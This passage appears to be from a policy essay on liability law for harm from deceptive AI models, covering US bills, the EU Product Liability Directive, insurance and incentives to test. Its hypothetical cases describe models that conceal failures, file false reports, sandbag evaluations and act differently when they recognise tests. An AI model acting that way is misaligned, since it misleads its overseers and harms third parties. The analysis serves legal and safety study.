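- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
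- The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this part of the bill ambitious.

The word "unintended" matters most for deception, because a developer could not escape liability by showing that its own model had deceived it. The rule suits a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim had no contract with the developer. It is less clear whether the rule would help the electrician, because the agent did not act against anyone in particular, and a court might decide that a false report to the manufacturer was not an action "against" a visitor.

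The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let victims sue a developer in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in" the product, so a developer could not argue that deception was never part of the design.

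A concealed flaw would affect these grounds differently. To win on warnings, the electrician would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the science of the time. To win on careless design, the electrician would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. On the fourth ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care", so it would not be excused because the model had fooled its testers.

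The bill also counts financial loss as harm, which would cover the manufacturer's idle production line. But it lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals as people who may sue, so the manufacturer might have no right to claim for that loss. National Law Review adds that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it was enacted, which could raise questions of fairness.

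Other proposals would protect developers. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, 2026). A federal bill, the RISE Act, would give developers a conditional liability shield in exchange for disclosing how they train and specify their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). An Illinois bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). These harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI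 harm*, 2026).

The developer of the pathogen model could well qualify for the Illinois shield, because it published the model's score of 27 in good faith and believing a test result is not obviously reckless. The shield would therefore work best for a developer whose model had deceived it, and the victims of an attack would bear the loss.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies first put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble classes AI developers as manufacturers.

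In Europe, the electrician would have to prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury. But the directive makes both easier to prove:

- Once the electrician has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
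- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the electrician needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. The last is particularly useful against a model that behaves well in front of experts. The first has a gap, because a developer that never tested its model for false reports has no test results to withhold.

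The electrician can claim the full amount from any company that is liable for the same damage, and no contract can take that right away. If the developer is outside the EU, the electrician can claim against an importer or the developer's authorised representative.

However, only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. The manufacturer therefore can't recover anything under it for its idle production line, and neither can the 40 job applicants whose files the agent never opened.

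In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of these cases. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed, under certain conditions, that a provider's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after the year's incidents with AI agents, some of which happened in testing. The revised Product Liability Directive may not cover the incidents in testing, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service in the EU. If a research model in an American test environment attacked a European company, the company would have to rely on national law.

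### Is a concealed flaw undiscoverable?

The directive contains a defence, dating from 1985, that fits deceptive models well. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer of the purchasing agent's model might rely on this defence.

The developer has a respectable case. Its model reported every failure honestly in tests, and outside evaluators got the same result. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, concede that the deepest audits are not yet feasible. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted this kind of defence in the case of a patient who had caught HIV from donated blood, because no practicable test would have found the virus in that donation. Developers may also keep useful products off the market if they must pay for flaws that no amount of care could have found.

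The defence that a defect could not have been discovered doesn't depend on what the developer itself knew. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that courts must look to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's normal practice. Research published by late 2026 shows that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. In 2001 an English court rejected the defence in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C, which suppliers at first had no way to screen for. The suppliers knew that some donations carried the infection, even though they couldn't tell which. By that reasoning, a developer that sells a model knowing that models can hide their flaws has accepted the risk.

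The English reasoning is probably too broad to apply to AI. The blood suppliers knew of a specific danger in a specific product, whereas "models sometimes conceal things" covers nearly any flaw in any model. If such general knowledge were enough to rule out the defence, it would hardly ever apply to AI, yet the EU's legislators chose to keep it.

It is more workable to ask whether any accessible method would have revealed this flaw in this model. The developer of the pathogen model would lose on that test, because removing the cues raised the model's score from 27 to 44 and revealed a skill that the ordinary exam had missed. A developer would have a much better claim if its model still looked honest after paired comparisons, activation steering and an examination of its internal computations. Since the developer has to prove the defence, it would need records of having tried all these methods,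 or convincing evidence that they would not have revealed the flaw.

The defence can also become harder to use over time for developers that run models on their own servers. It refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and under the directive a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The "or" is ambiguous, but on the reading that better protects victims, the flaw must have stayed undiscoverable throughout. If someone publishes a better honesty test in June, a developer that doesn't run it on the model it released in January could lose the defence for later injuries.

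In the 1997 case, the court's legal adviser said that a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know, for example, of a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria had published only in Chinese in a local journal. Today, a laboratory might similarly invent a way to expose sandbagging and keep it secret. Its competitors could still argue that the flaw was undiscoverable, but the same argument from the laboratory would not be very credible.

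Member states may remove the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg have long done without it. States can keep existing exceptions to the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exception must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government could plausibly meet those conditions for frontier models that might help someone cause mass casualties, but it would have more trouble justifying an exception for every chatbot.

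### Putting the cost where the remedy is

Apart from compensating victims, liability is supposed to make companies prevent harm. It does this best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and a simple example shows how much can depend on that. (All the figures are invented.)

A model has 100 deployers, and each faces $200,000 of expected harm. The developer could fix the model for $2 million, which would halve the harm. Each deployer could also monitor the model for $30,000, which would cut whatever harm remained by a quarter.

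| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring alone | $3 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Fix alone | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Both | $5 million | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |

Fixing the model without monitoring it costs the least. Monitoring is worthwhile if the model hasn't been fixed, because it saves each deployer $50,000, but not if it has, because monitoring then costs $30,000 and saves only $25,000.

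Suppose the law makes only the deployers pay for the harm. Each of them monitors the system, because doing so lowers its own costs from $200,000 to $180,000. A fix would cost the developer $2 million and save it nothing, so the developer doesn't make one. The total cost across the 100 deployers is $18 million, which is $6 million more than necessary, even though each company has acted in its own financial interest.

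In theory, the deployers could pay for the fix themselves. If each gave the developer $20,000, the payments would cover it, and each deployer's costs would fall from $180,000 to $120,000. But the fix improves the model for everyone, so each deployer would prefer the others to pay. Organising 100 companies also takes time and legal work.

Verification is the bigger obstacle when the flaw is deception. A deployer that pays for a fix needs to know that the fix worked, but a model that still conceals failures may look honest in any demonstration. A developer paid in advance could keep the $2 million and deliver a model that is only better at recognising tests. It might do so in good faith. A deployer that pays $20,000 for a worthless fix and stops monitoring ends up with costs of $220,000, more than if it had taken no precautions.

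With these figures, a deployer should buy the fix only if it thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the fix works. Between 27% and 80%, it should also keep monitoring, so the total is $12.5 million if the fix does work. Deployers will stop monitoring, and bring the total down to $12 million, only if they are at least 80% confident.

They could make payment depend on the results of an independent evaluator's test, which would run the old and new versions on staged failures that resemble real work. Since a fix that everyone trusts saves $6 million, even an expensive evaluation could be worth its price. The developer could instead promise to cover any harm the model causes after the fix. The deployers would then have less need to trust the test, because a worthless fix would cost the developer up to $20 million.

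Making the developer liable by law has the same effect without 100 negotiations. The developer would spend $2 million to avoid $10 million of harm, and the deployers would be right not to monitor. Even if the developer bore only 27% of the harm, the fix would pay for itself whether or not the deployers monitored.

However, developer liability alone isn't always best. If monitoring cost only $20,000, it would be worthwhile even for a fixed model, and using both precautions would reduce the total to $11.5 million. Deployers who paid for none of the harm would have no reason to monitor, so courts would need to hold each company responsible for the precautions it should have taken. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts divide the cost according to each company's actual contribution to the harm.

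Contracts can undo any of these rules. If a developer requires its customers to reimburse it for every claim, the companies end up with the $18 million result again. The institute's bills would void such contracts, and Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability then gives developers a strong reason to make models safe before release. The AI LEAD Act would also bar enforcement of terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

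All these calculations assume that the developer knows about the flaw. If it doesn't, liability must first give it a reason to look for flaws.

### Insurance and empty pockets

Insurance spreads the cost of rare accidents, and an insurer that charges less for safer models rewards precautions. But AI models are hard to insure because many customers share the same flaw. Suppose each deployer's $200,000 of expected harm is a 1% yearly chance of losing $20 million. If the accidents are independent, an insurer that covers all 100 deployers will pay for at most four accidents, or $80 million, in more than 99 years out of 100. If one hidden flaw causes all the accidents at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $2 billion. The average loss is $20 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs far more capital and will charge for it. Some insurers prefer not to take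 the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

Deception also makes insurance harder to price. Insurers set prices partly from test results, so a model that sandbags could get its developer a discount. The insurer will usually know less about the model than the developer does. It can ask for transcripts and paired comparisons, or refuse to pay if the developer concealed what it knew, but it is still exposed to whatever the model concealed from both of them.

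Without insurance, liability gives a company with few assets too little reason to be careful, since it can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident, and a $2 million fix would halve that chance. A developer with $100 million in assets would lose at most $1 million a year on average, and the fix would save it only $500,000 of that. It won't buy the fix, even though the fix would prevent $10 million of expected harm. In this example, a developer would need at least $400 million in assets for the fix to be worth buying.

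The AI LEAD Act would let a victim collect from the deployer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that might disappear or be unable to pay, though a deployer that is a small software firm may be no richer than the developer. The EU directive lets member states compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money. Governments could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would insist on the fix, provided it could tell whether the fix was real.

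No AI company or ordinary insurer could pay for an attack that caused $500 billion of harm. American nuclear law offers one model. Operators must carry private insurance, and after a serious accident at any plant they all contribute to a common pool, while the law limits what they owe beyond that. A pool would give AI developers a financial interest in one another's safety, which might make them more willing to share methods of catching deception. But above the limit, victims depend on the government. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has instead proposed that when a company causes harm it can pay for, and the same conduct could easily have led to a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages to reflect that uninsurable risk. Developers would then pay for some near misses while they are still solvent, but they would also have another reason to keep quiet about them.

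### The price of finding out

Whether liability encourages a developer to look for hidden flaws depends on how the rule treats a developer who didn't know about them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the flaw in the 100-deployer example, a search would find it 70% of the time, and the deployers don't monitor.

Under strict liability, a developer that doesn't search faces an expected cost of $2 million (10% of $20 million). If it searches and fixes what it finds, its expected cost falls to $1.44 million, not counting the search itself, so it gains from searching if the search costs less than $560,000.

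If the developer pays only for flaws it knew about, the incentive reverses. It pays nothing if it doesn't search. If it does search, it has a 7% chance of finding the flaw, and must then spend $2 million on the fix and pay for $10 million of remaining harm. That costs it $840,000 on average, so it would refuse to search even if the search were free.

Negligence falls between these, and its effect depends on whether courts treat searching for problems as part of reasonable care. If they do, a developer that never looked has to pay for harm from problems a proper search would have found, so it no longer profits from ignorance. If courts consider only what the developer did with what it knew, negligence discourages searching almost as much as a rule that imposes liability only for known problems.

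Even under strict liability, companies may also avoid documenting deception because the records can be used against them in court. A report in which a company's own engineers describe a deceptive model is strong evidence for a victim and can lead to punitive damages. American federal courts already limit this deterrent for repairs. To encourage improvements, they generally don't let a victim use a product change made after an accident to prove that the old version was defective.

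Lawmakers could extend similar protection to honesty tests, but a complete ban on using test results in court would deprive victims like the electrician of the only proof that the model regularly made false reports. A narrower rule would let victims use the results to prove a defect, but bar them from seeking punitive damages on that basis if the developer had promptly warned its customers and started work on a fix. Lawmakers would also need a rule for developers that don't test. If European safety rules required a test for concealed failures, a developer that skipped it would break a mandatory requirement, and under the new directive the court would presume that its model was defective.
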